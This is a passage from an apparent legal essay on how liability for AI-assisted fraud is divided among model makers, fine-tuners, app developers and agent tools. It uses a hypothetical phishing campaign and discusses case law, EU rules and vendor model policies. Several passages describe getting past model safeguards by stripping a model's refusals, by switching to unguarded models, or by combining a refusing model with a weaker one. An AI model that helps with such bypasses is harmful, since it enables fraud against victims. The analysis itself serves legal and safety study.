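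The suppliers' knowledge isn't added together either. Someone with the records of the search engine, the chatbot and the agent tool would suspect phishing, but each company has only its own records. The Supreme Court said in *Taamneh* that a defendant must have helped with an actual wrong, and that helping an "enterprise" in general is not enough. Nothing in its reasoning allows a claimant to combine one company's knowledge with another's assistance.

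A court may, however, add up small acts by the same helper. Linda Hamilton's years of bookkeeping were important to Welch's burglaries, although no single cheque she entered was. Similarly, if the maker of the closed model knew what the man was doing, a court could consider all 400 translations together rather than treat each as a trivial favour.

An agreement can make someone liable for more than their own small contribution, because members of a conspiracy normally answer for the foreseeable acts that other members commit to further their plan. If the hobbyist and the fraudster agreed to split the stolen money, the hobbyist could be liable for the whole fraud, even if he had contributed only an old copy of a model. An ordinary contract between suppliers does not have this effect, because the suppliers have not agreed to commit a crime. The maker of the chatbot and the developer of the writing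 app, for example, agreed only to run the app.

Shared knowledge is a weaker connection. Suppose the suppliers compare their records, work out the fraudster's whole plan, and all continue to serve him. They have not necessarily agreed on anything, but each would now find it much harder to describe its help as innocent. Companies can still share information about criminals, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done through published reports. A company that learns of a fraud and stops helping has little to fear from the law of complicity, because the risk falls mainly on companies that carry on.

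### Three suppliers in the phishing campaign

The maker of the closed model translated the fraudster's notices as it would have for anyone. It knows that some of its customers are criminals, but such general knowledge was not enough for liability in *Taamneh* or *Smith & Wesson*. A victim could reply that the chatbot composed these texts specifically for the fraudster, which is more direct help than hosting texts he wrote himself. That is a fair distinction, and under the *Halberstam* approach it would let her win with somewhat weaker evidence of knowledge. But she would still need some evidence, and the fraudster took care to look like an ordinary customer.

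The hobbyist's advertising probably matters more than his removal of the model's refusals. A model that never refuses has lawful uses, such as writing crime fiction or training bank staff to recognise scams, so he has not tailored it to fraud in the sense of *Cox*. If he advertises it only as "uncensored", he may be indifferent to what people do with it. But if he recommends it for emptying strangers' bank accounts, he has encouraged the crime and given a prosecutor good evidence of purpose under the Model Penal Code.

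Under *Taamneh*, the hobbyist can be an accomplice without knowing the fraudster's name or the details of his plan, although a looser connection to the crime requires stronger evidence of intent. The victim can also identify the fraud and the man who committed it, which Mexico could not do for the illegal gun sales in its lawsuit.

The writing app is the hardest case. Suppose a bank writes to the app's developer five times, each time naming the fraudster's account and enclosing a victim's complaint, and the developer does nothing. If this were a copyright case, *Cox* would protect the developer, which has encouraged no wrongdoing and sells a product with many lawful uses. In a fraud case, Sotomayor's reasoning would help the victim more. The notices to Cox identified a connection that a whole household might share, but the bank's letters identify one person's account, and the developer can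 read his drafts, so very little of the informational gap remains.

The developer could still argue that it treated the fraudster like any other customer and that *Taamneh* found no general duty to close a criminal's account. This argument would fail if the developer had responded to the warnings by offering him a discount on a larger subscription, because it would then have acted much like the drug seller in *Direct Sales*. If it merely ignored the warnings, a court that rejected the aiding-and-abetting claim might still find the developer negligent.

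### Whether a company knows what its AI system processes

In most conversations with a chatbot, no employee of the company reads what the user has written, but the company's software processes every word. If that processing counts as knowledge, the company knows almost everything its users ask for. Otherwise, the law of complicity will rarely apply to the company, because it may know almost nothing about their requests.

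Companies ordinarily know things through people, such as their employees. The Model Penal Code defines knowledge as awareness, and few people would say that a spam filter is aware of the messages it sorts. *Taamneh* gives some support to the view that a company doesn't know about content merely because its software processed it. The platforms' algorithms processed every ISIS video and matched it with viewers, but the Court described them as "agnostic" about the content and did not treat this processing as knowledge of any particular video on the companies' part. If it counted as knowledge, a company with a billion users would be a knowing helper in every crime that passed through its computers.

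There are also good arguments that a company can acquire knowledge through its chatbot. A recommendation algorithm can work the same way whether or not a video is lawful, but a chatbot's answer depends on the meaning of the request, and developers train chatbots to refuse requests that look criminal. If a bank clerk translated a fraudulent letter and understood its purpose, the bank could hardly claim ignorance. If only people can acquire knowledge for a company, the bank could protect itself by replacing the clerk with a chatbot, without making its customers any safer.

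Singapore's highest court considered a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Automated trades had exchanged one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate, and the court had to decide whether one side knew the other was making a mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the trading software. This is reasonable for software that follows fixed rules, but the developers of a language model do not write its answers in advance and cannot foresee most of them. A court that looked only at what they knew during training would nearly always conclude that the company knew nothing about a particular fraud.

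It may be better to ask what the company did with the results of the processing. A warning that an employee read is much stronger evidence of knowledge than an answer that nobody saw. The claimants in the Tumbler Ridge cases don't need to argue that software can know things, because they allege that people at OpenAI discussed whether to tell the police about the shooter. Joshi alleges that OpenAI's systems never flagged the Florida gunman's conversations for human review, so a claim of complicity in that case might well depend on such an argument.

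Unread warnings fall between these two cases. Suppose the chatbot company's filter labels the fraudster's account as probable fraud 50 times, but managers have decided that nobody will read the labels. Under section 2.02(7) of the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. The managers could say they knew only that some accounts were fraudulent, as the gun makers knew only that some dealers were dishonest. But the gun makers would have had to investigate independent businesses to learn more, while the managers could have found the fraudster's name in their own records. Courts should be less willing to excuse a company's ignorance when the company chose to remain ignorant.

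Information may also be spread across one company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what several employees knew and attribute the total to the bank. If the chatbot's maker also owned the search engine, a victim might ask a court to combine the two products' records in the same way. Other courts have hesitated to do this when a wrong requires intent, because scattered pieces of information don't show that anyone intended it. If a court accepted that processing information counts as knowing it, a company might know about every fraud its chatbot had helped with, but a claimant would still have to show that the company had culpably taken part in hers.

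## How the law divides liability among model makers, modifiers and app makers

Under product liability law, victims can seek compensation without proving what a company knew. The maker of a defective product generally must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if it took reasonable care. The defect may be a flaw in one item, an unsafe design or a missing warning. When several companies contribute to a product, courts have to decide which of them count as its makers and how much each should pay.

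### Suppliers of components

Under section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which many American courts follow, a company that supplies a part for someone else's finished product can be liable if the part is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable when the part is sound, if it substantially took part in integrating the part into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

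Suppose a toy company buys batteries and puts them where a small child can reach and swallow them. If the batteries leak acid, the battery maker is liable for the burns. If they work perfectly, only the toy company is liable if a child swallows one, unless the battery maker's engineers helped design the compartment. This rule protects companies that sell general-purpose parts and can't inspect everything their customers make with them.

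In the phishing campaign, the model inside the writing app produced fluent, accurate text, so a court might well find that the model was not defective. The model's maker would then be liable for a defect in the app only if it had helped build the app, perhaps by sending engineers to adapt the model to the app's customers. Publishing general instructions for developers would probably not be enough. But unlike a battery, a model supplies most of what the product does, so an unsafe feature of the app is more likely to come from the model.

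### Google and the Character.AI case

The best-known application of this rule to AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an order the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued on 21 May 2025. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after ten months of using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

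Judge Anne Conway had to decide whether to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, a court assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they support a plausible claim. The order's factual account of Google is therefore Garcia's, and no court has tested it against evidence.

According to that account, the founders developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it for safety reasons. They left in 2021 and started their own company. From May 2023, Google gave it cloud computing in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. A $2.7 billion licensing deal followed in August 2024, after Sewell had died, so it can't have contributed to his death.

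Judge Conway let two kinds of claim against Google go ahead, one treating it as a component supplier and the other accusing it of aiding and abetting:

| What the claims required | What Garcia alleged | What a trial might have examined |
|---|---|---|
| Google supplied a component | Google contributed technology, and its staff first built the underlying model there | Whether the app contained anything of Google's |
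| It substantially took part in the integration | The app could not have existed without Google's cloud services and chips | Whether Google did more than rent out computers |
| The integration made the app defective and caused the death | The model's human-like manner led Sewell to read too much into its words | Whether that manner came from Google's work or the app maker's |
| Google actually knew of the wrong | Its employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA | Whether it believed that later changes had dealt with them |
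| It gave substantial help | It fitted its cloud services to the company's needs | Whether other customers got the same service |

The order limits the component theory. Google would not have been a supplier if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. The judge cited an earlier case in which drug companies did not become component suppliers just because a generic manufacturer copied their labels.

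Her reasoning about the cloud services is less convincing. She contrasted Google with a car-seat maker that had designed its seats together with a car company. Another court had found that this joint design work was not substantial participation, and renting out computers seems to involve even less design work. The chips might count as components, but the alleged defect was in the model, not the chips. The claim is stronger for the technology that Google allegedly contributed to the model.

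Google's spokesperson said that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). Google also argued that nobody can aid and abet a product defect, because a manufacturer can be strictly liable without knowing about the defect, while a helper must have actual knowledge. The judge rejected this argument because a helper can know about a defect even when the law doesn't require the manufacturer to know.

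Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), supported Google's request for an immediate appeal. They argued that Character Technologies had merely selected and configured tools from Google's ordinary range, as any business customer does. If supplying those tools counted as substantial help, they warned, companies that deliver web pages, process payments or send text messages could face similar claims. This is a serious objection to the cloud theory on its own, but it doesn't answer the allegation that Google's employees had already identified the dangers of the model behind the app. Few payment companies could know of such dangers in a customer's product.

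In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman feared that the component theory might reach any company that lets others build on its model. Model makers might respond by offering only their own finished products. The order doesn't go quite that far, because it requires a defective part or substantial participation. But most chatbots have a human-like manner, so Goldman's fear would be justified if courts treated that manner as a defect in the model itself. He also pointed out that the judge could not yet consider evidence of safety improvements made after Google's early research.

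The product claims could proceed only where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas its chatbots expressed. A phishing victim would have to make the same distinction. She might argue that an agent tool's lack of sending limits is a design defect, but she would struggle to argue the same about a persuasive sentence.

In July 2025, Judge Conway refused the request for an immediate appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports that she refused because the case would continue even if the companies won the appeal, and because the appeals court would have to examine the factual allegations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI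 agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court documents did not disclose the settlement terms, as Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) notes.

No court therefore decided whether the app was defective or whether Google had helped make it defective. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* goes too far in describing Google's substantial assistance as established. The court's order does show that a claim against an upstream supplier can survive long enough to pressure the supplier to settle. But the order doesn't bind other courts, and OpenAI is still arguing in the Florida State University cases that ChatGPT is not a product.

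### When a modifier takes over under the EU AI Act

A supplier can also argue that someone changed its product after it was supplied. The traditional American rule, in section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, covers products that reach the user without substantial change, though many courts hold a manufacturer liable for changes it should have foreseen. European law has written rules on modification, but the rules for deciding who must follow safety regulations differ from those for deciding who must compensate a victim.

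The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider" of a system or model, and regulators enforce these duties, partly through fines. Under Article 25 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a firm that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants takes over the provider's duties for that tool. The original provider must still cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

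The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the industry association Leaseurope, the provisions for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. Until then, a company that takes over a high-risk system inherits few of the duties in these provisions.

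In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Even then, the modifier has to document only its changes and new training data, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

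Ordinary fine-tuning, including by hobbyists, falls far below this threshold. That spares thousands of small developers from paperwork designed for large companies. But computing power is a poor measure of danger when someone can remove a model's refusals with little computation. The guidelines are not legally binding and apply only to the AI Act, so a modifier below the threshold may still be liable to a victim under other laws.

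### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, deals with compensation. It covers products that companies place on the EU market from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start date one day earlier by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Continued use alone does not bring a model already on the market before that date under the new rules.

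The Directive expressly treats software as a product. The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for its defects, including those caused by a component integrated within the manufacturer's control. The component's maker is also liable if the component was defective and made the product defective. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the finished product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. This resembles the American rule, but the Directive has no separate category for a supplier that helped integrate a non-defective part.

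A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A model maker therefore can't rely entirely on tests of its model in isolation if it knows that customers will connect the model to an agent tool. It is less clear how far this extends to a rival's chatbot that a user consults separately.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. The modifier can escape liability for a defect in a part that the modification didn't affect. If product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it creates or increases a hazard and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment.

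Removing a model's refusals easily fits the second half of that definition, but it may not fit the first. If the original maker's risk assessment predicted that people would remove the refusals, their removal may not count as substantial. The modifier would then not become the manufacturer, so a careful assessment could keep responsibility with the original maker. A change is also within the original manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it, and an open licence that allows anyone to alter a model might count as authorisation. Courts have not yet decided whether it does.

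The Directive probably doesn't apply to the hobbyist in either case. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and a modifier counts as a manufacturer only if it supplies or uses the product commercially. A company that built his copy into a paid app could still be liable for defects in that app.

The phishing victim faces a larger obstacle, because the Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data, but doesn't list money lost in a fraud. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies that sell AI agents under their own brands will be strictly liable for injuries to people, but not for money an agent loses. A victim who lost only money would have to rely on contract law or other national rules.

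Where the Directive does apply, it helps victims who lack information about a chain of suppliers. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely. A court must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage. Breaches of duties under the AI Act could therefore help victims get compensation.

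The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (October 2026), Jahangir and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the value chain. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament's centrist groups disagree about whether to revive such rules.

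### A model bill on substantial alteration

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, published a model bill for American states to adopt. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis) treats advanced general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer can avoid being treated as the manufacturer only by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm.

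The bill counts a change as a substantial alteration only if it affected the model's abilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. This excludes routine fine-tuning and any change that the developer knew, or should have known, the release would make possible. The maker of an open-weight model could therefore rarely blame someone who removed its refusals, because companies know that people do this.

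That gives developers a reason to consider misuse before they publish weights, when they can still prevent it. But a developer who foresees that somebody will alter a model may not be able to stop them after release. Under the bill, the claimant must prove a defect and proximate cause, so a developer isn't liable just because the alteration was foreseeable. Much would depend on whether a court considered an open model defective just because people can remove its safeguards.

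The European rules and the bill lead to a similar result for the hobbyist:

| Rule | When a modifier takes over | The hobbyist who removed the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, changed systems | Rebranding or substantially modifying a high-risk system, or turning another system into one | Does not take over, because his general-purpose copy is not a high-risk system |
| Commission guidelines, changed models | Using more than a third of the original training compute | Does not take over, because he used far less |
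| Product Liability Directive | Making an unforeseen, riskier change outside the maker's control and supplying the result commercially | Probably does not take over, because he gave the copy away |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Making an unforeseeable change that proximately caused the harm | Probably does not take over, because the change was foreseeable |

The hobbyist may still be liable for negligence or for aiding and abetting, though he probably can't afford to pay much. The table doesn't make the original maker automatically liable, and both could owe the victim nothing under these rules.

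### Who pays when one defendant cannot

Suppose a phishing victim wins $1 million in damages, and the court assigns 70 percent of the fault to the fraudster, 20 percent to the app maker and 10 percent to the model maker. The fraudster is insolvent. (The example assumes that the law allows her to recover this kind of loss.)

Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share of the damages. Under joint and several liability, the victim can demand the full amount from any defendant, though she can't collect more than that amount in total. A defendant that pays more than its share can then seek contribution, meaning repayment from the others. Some places also reallocate an insolvent defendant's share among the remaining defendants in proportion to their fault.

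| Rule | Victim recovers | App maker pays | Model maker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several, before contribution | $1,000,000 | Anything up to $1,000,000 | Anything up to $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several, after contribution and reallocation | $1,000,000 | About $667,000 | About $333,000 |

Without reallocation, it matters whom the victim pursues first. If she collects everything from the model maker, the model maker can recover only $200,000 from the app maker, so it bears $800,000 of the loss with only 10 percent of the fault. This is the main argument against joint liability, and it worries large companies most because victims pursue whoever has money. But several-only liability leaves an innocent victim with a $700,000 loss even though both companies were at fault.

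Several-only liability also weakens the incentive to prevent crime. If the app maker could certainly have prevented this fraud with a $250,000 precaution, the precaution would have cost well below the total loss. But an app maker that expected to pay only $200,000 in damages would save money by skipping it. A company has less financial reason to guard against criminals who can't pay when courts assign them more of the fault.

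American states differ widely, but some have special rules for defendants that failed to prevent someone else's intentional wrong. Section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* makes a defendant that failed to protect someone from a specific risk of intentional wrongdoing liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), Florida's supreme court refused to let businesses that had failed to protect a customer in a car park reduce their liability by assigning fault to the gunman. Florida has since abolished joint liability for most negligence claims, but its statute still exempts actions based on an intentional wrong. In ordinary negligence cases, California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but liable only for their own shares of non-economic losses such as pain and suffering.

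The Product Liability Directive allows joint and several liability, and a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what a manufacturer owes. A company that pays can seek repayment from the others, but a manufacturer can agree to waive that right against a small or very small company that supplied a defective software component. The Future of Life Institute's bill would also make developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable where their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. It would void contracts that require others in the chain to cover a frontier developer's liability, which could otherwise leave a small app maker paying for a defect in a large company's model.

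### Three ways to set the shares

The 70, 20 and 10 percent in the example measure fault, but a court could instead divide the loss by how much each party contributed to the harm, or by how cheaply each could have prevented it. These methods may produce different shares. An app maker that ignored five letters about a fraudster is more at fault than a model maker that had no warning, even if the model contributed more to the fraud.

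Fault is the most familiar basis for dividing liability and fits the idea that people should pay for what they did wrong. But a court must then compare different kinds of carelessness, such as ignoring a warning and skipping a test, which have no common unit. Section 8 of the *Restatement* on apportionment combines fault with causation, directing courts to consider both the nature of each party's risky conduct and the strength of its causal connection to the harm. The Future of Life Institute's bill also mixes the two. It describes contribution as "proportionate causal contribution", but lists access to information about the model's risks among the factors for calculating it.

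Guido Calabresi developed the third approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and preventing them, which often means placing the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. If the app maker could have stopped the fraud with a $5,000 check, while the model maker would have needed a $50,000 filter, the app maker should bear the loss under this approach.

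The answer can change when the court looks beyond one fraud. If 100 apps use the same model, one $50,000 filter that protects them all is cheaper than 100 separate checks costing $500,000 in total. The victim's bank might be able to prevent fraud even more cheaply by delaying suspicious transfers, although it did nothing to help the fraudster. Calabresi's approach is therefore better for deciding who should take precautions in future than who deserves blame for a past crime. It also tends to select one party, whereas a good defence against fraud may need several.

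### Dividing a joint effect

Dividing liability by causal contribution has to account for compounding, because neither contributor produces the joint effect alone. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, sets each contributor's share by averaging what it adds across every possible order of adding the contributors. The shares add up to the total, contributors with identical effects get equal shares, and a contributor that never adds anything gets nothing.

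Take the weaker and the capable model that Jones and colleagues combined, which scored 3.3 and 0 percent alone and 42.7 percent together.

| Order of arrival | Weaker model adds | Capable model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model first | 3.3 points | 39.4 points |
| Capable model first | 42.7 points | 0 points |
| Average | 23.0 points | 19.7 points |

If nothing is achieved when neither model is used, each model's share is what it achieves alone plus half of the interaction term. The capable model's share is 19.7 of the 42.7 points, or about 46 percent, although it refused every harmful request and contributed by answering harmless ones. A court that treated this share as fault would assign nearly half the blame to a model maker whose safeguard had worked as intended.

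Adding the attacker as a third contributor makes the difference between cause and fault even clearer. The models do no harm without him, and he needs at least one of them to succeed. Averaging over the six possible orders gives him 14.8 points, the weaker model 14.8 and the capable model 13.1. Because the formula doesn't account for intention, the person who planned the attack gets about 35 percent, the same share as the weaker model.

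Calculating the Shapley value also takes more information than courts usually have. Six suppliers can form 64 combinations, including the one with no supplier, and an exact calculation generally needs a success rate for each. A court has only one fraud to examine, and nobody can repeat it with different tools. The Shapley value could still help an expert explain why a supplier's share shouldn't depend on whether its tool was used first or last, but it can't show whether the supplier should have acted differently.

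### The problem of many hands

Damages have to be divided because the victim should receive $1 million only once, but blame may not have to be. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem that when many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected both holding the person at the top responsible for everything and blaming only the organisation. He preferred to judge individuals by what they did and knew, and did not accept others' involvement as an excuse in itself.

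The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum examined this problem in computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Faulty software, missing hardware protection, poor testing and an inadequate response to early reports all contributed. Nissenbaum warned that when a failure has many causes, people may wrongly conclude that nobody is accountable. She supported strict liability for producers of consumer software, partly because it would encourage them to take more care.

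Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that one person's responsibility for a harm need not shrink because others contributed to it. He rejected the idea that responsibility is like a bucket that empties as people share it out. If two people plan a murder together and both take part, each can be fully responsible for the death, even though a court would not order them to compensate the family twice over.

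The number of contributors can still matter indirectly, because someone with a small role may know less about the plan, have less power to stop it or have good reason to trust another person's checks. These are reasons to blame someone less, but only if they are true of that person. The writing app's developer received five letters naming the fraudster's account, and would be no less to blame if the fraudster had used 50 other products instead of five. The search engine company had no warning and provided an ordinary service, so it would not be to blame even if it had been his only supplier.

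The hardest case is one in which every supplier relied on another to look for fraud and nobody did, so each can point to another's failure to check. Sometimes that reliance is reasonable, for instance when another company has promised to make the checks and has a good record of doing so. But a company that assumes, without asking, that someone else is checking has itself been careless and can be fully to blame for that carelessness.

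## How to divide safeguards along the chain

If every supplier assumes another is checking for fraud, nobody may be checking. But having all of them run the same checks would be wasteful. How much protection a safeguard adds depends on whether a harmful request can bypass it.

### Layers and alternatives

Suppose every request goes through three checks, one in the app, one in the model and one on the model's output, and each check misses 10 percent of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, only 0.1 percent of harmful requests get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the checks all miss the same requests, 10 percent get through, and two of the checks add nothing.

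Real checks probably fall between these extremes. If half of each check's misses are requests that all three miss, slightly more than 5 percent get through, and ten more checks with the same blind spot would hardly lower that figure. A company therefore gains more from a check that uses different information, such as how many people a message goes to, than from another filter that reads the same text.

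Unlike extra layers on one path, rival providers weaken protection, because a user refused by one can try another. If three companies each block 90 percent of harmful requests and their filters fail independently, the chance that at least one lets a request through is 27.1 percent (1 − 0.9³). Shared blind spots matter less here than they do for layers. If all three filters miss the same requests, trying the second and third companies gains the user nothing, and the chance stays at 10 percent.

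If all three companies add a second, independent check of the same quality, the 27.1 percent falls to 3.0 percent. If only one of them does, it falls to 19.8 percent. If one company has no checks, a user who tries everything always succeeds, however careful the other two are. The fraudster is in that position for anything the hobbyist's copy of the open-weight model can write. Safeguards elsewhere can still stop people who give up after a refusal, or who need something the copy can't do.

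Extra layers also block more requests from honest users. If each of three checks wrongly blocks 2 percent of harmless requests, and the mistakes are independent, together they block 5.9 percent. An honest user can also go to a rival, but a business that has built its product on one model can't easily do that for each refused request.

### Relying on someone else's check

It can be reasonable for one supplier to be more permissive because others will catch what it misses, but much more harm can get through if every supplier does this. Suppose three suppliers run independent checks, each of which misses 10 percent of harmful requests. If one relaxes its check so that it misses 30 percent, the share that gets past all three rises only from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, and that supplier may refuse far fewer honest users. If all three relax their checks this much, 2.7 percent get through, 27 times the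 original share.

A company can justify relaxing its own check by pointing to other checks only if those checks exist, catch what its own misses, and belong to companies that aren't relaxing theirs for the same reason. They must also be on the same path. A rival's strict filter doesn't make up for a company's lax one, because requests to the lax company never pass through the rival's filter.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a version of this argument. In gray areas, Claude "doesn't need to act as if it were the last line of defense" because it can rely on independent safeguards run by Anthropic and by operators, the businesses that build products on the model. To keep Claude from being overcautious, Anthropic accepts that it will sometimes do something mildly harmful.

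Anthropic can confirm part of that assumption because it runs its own filters and monitoring, but it knows less about the operators. The developer of a small writing app might skip adding a filter because it expects Claude to refuse harmful requests, and then each would be relying on the other. Anthropic could prevent this by requiring operators to say which checks they run, or by setting the model's caution as if they ran none.

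The constitution doesn't extend this reliance to the worst harms. Claude must refuse to help create biological weapons whatever an operator or user says, and some tasks may be so dangerous that it should decline even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm. That exception makes sense, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 percent is tolerable for clumsy scam letters but not for weapons that could kill thousands.

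OpenAI's equivalent document is the *Model Spec*, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* includes the principle that OpenAI's models must never help cause harms of high or critical severity, including violence. OpenAI also applies this principle to its related policies, so the commitment doesn't depend on refusals alone.

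A phishing campaign probably isn't severe enough to fall under that principle. OpenAI said in 2025 that, for less extreme cases, the *Spec* balances users' autonomy against precautions to avoid facilitating harm or abuse. A newer version, dated 18 August 2026, may be worded differently.

### How Anthropic weighs facilitated harm

Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that another person freely chooses to do with Claude's help. In one example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, even if both did something wrong. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what it is asked to do.

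This resembles Hart and Honoré's view that another person's later free choice breaks the chain of causation, except that Anthropic thinks such a choice only reduces the weight of the harm. Whether Claude would be the proximate cause is one factor among several, including how likely, severe, widespread and reversible the harm is. A user who lies to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for any harm that results.

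Another factor is whether the information is freely available. Anthropic is more willing to let Claude explain which household chemicals are dangerous to mix because that information is freely available and useful for safety. But if someone asks for detailed instructions for making a dangerous gas, Anthropic wants Claude to be more hesitant, even if the person could find them elsewhere.

Anthropic also recommends imagining that 1,000 users have sent the same message, because Claude's answer is more like a policy than a single decision. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a translation of a routine customer notice, and one of them is the fraudster. Refusing would fail 999 people to inconvenience one, who could get his translation somewhere else. The model should translate the notice, and a safeguard with access to more than one notice should catch the fraudster. Anthropic suggests that thinking in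 terms of policies can also help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, but the model can consider only the parts it receives.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's web page for *Claude's Constitution* still described the document as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. The page also says that some specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, and that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to it. The constitution is therefore evidence of Anthropic's aims, but only tests can show how well a model follows it.

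### Who could stop the phishing campaign

The suppliers in the phishing campaign differ in which signs of fraud they could notice, what they could do about them, and how much their precautions would bother everyone else:

| Party | Clearest sign of fraud | What it could stop | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the closed model | One account drafting notices for many unrelated companies | Further drafts and translations | Refused translations, stored histories |
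| Maker of the open-weight model | None after release | Some dangerous abilities, before release | A later or less capable model |
| Fine-tuner (the hobbyist) | None, though he knows what he removed | The posting of an unguarded copy | Novelists and researchers lose a model that never refuses |
| Developer of the writing app | Drafts in a bank's name, complaints about the account | The account | Log-ins, some wrongly closed accounts |
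| Search engine | Many searches for private individuals | Very little | Worse results for employers, journalists and old friends |
| Maker of the agent tool | Similar messages to hundreds of strangers | Mass sending | Delays for charities, clubs and small businesses |

The writing step is a poor place to concentrate safeguards because the fraudster can use the hobbyist's unguarded copy instead. Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, so he defrauds 328 of 1,000 targets. If every guarded tool refuses him and the hobbyist's copy writes messages that convince only 70 percent of targets, he still defrauds 287. A sending limit of 100 targets would leave about 41 victims, even if every message were convincing.

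A sending limit also doesn't require anyone to judge what a message means. The agent tool could make new customers wait a day before writing to more than 100 strangers. This would be a small nuisance to a charity but a much larger one to a fraudster who expects to lose his account soon. He could look for another sending tool, so the limit works best if most such tools have one. The last step, moving the money, may be an even better place for a safeguard, since every version of the fraud has to go through a bank.

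The maker of the open-weight model has to do nearly all of its work before release, because it can't monitor or recall the copies afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter its users excessively, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

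Before releasing a model, its maker can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this can work for whole fields of scientific knowledge, such as those related to biological weapons, and that one filtering method used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. Filtering seems to work less well for simpler tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. It would do little against phishing, because writing a fake letter from a bank takes the same skill as writing a real one.

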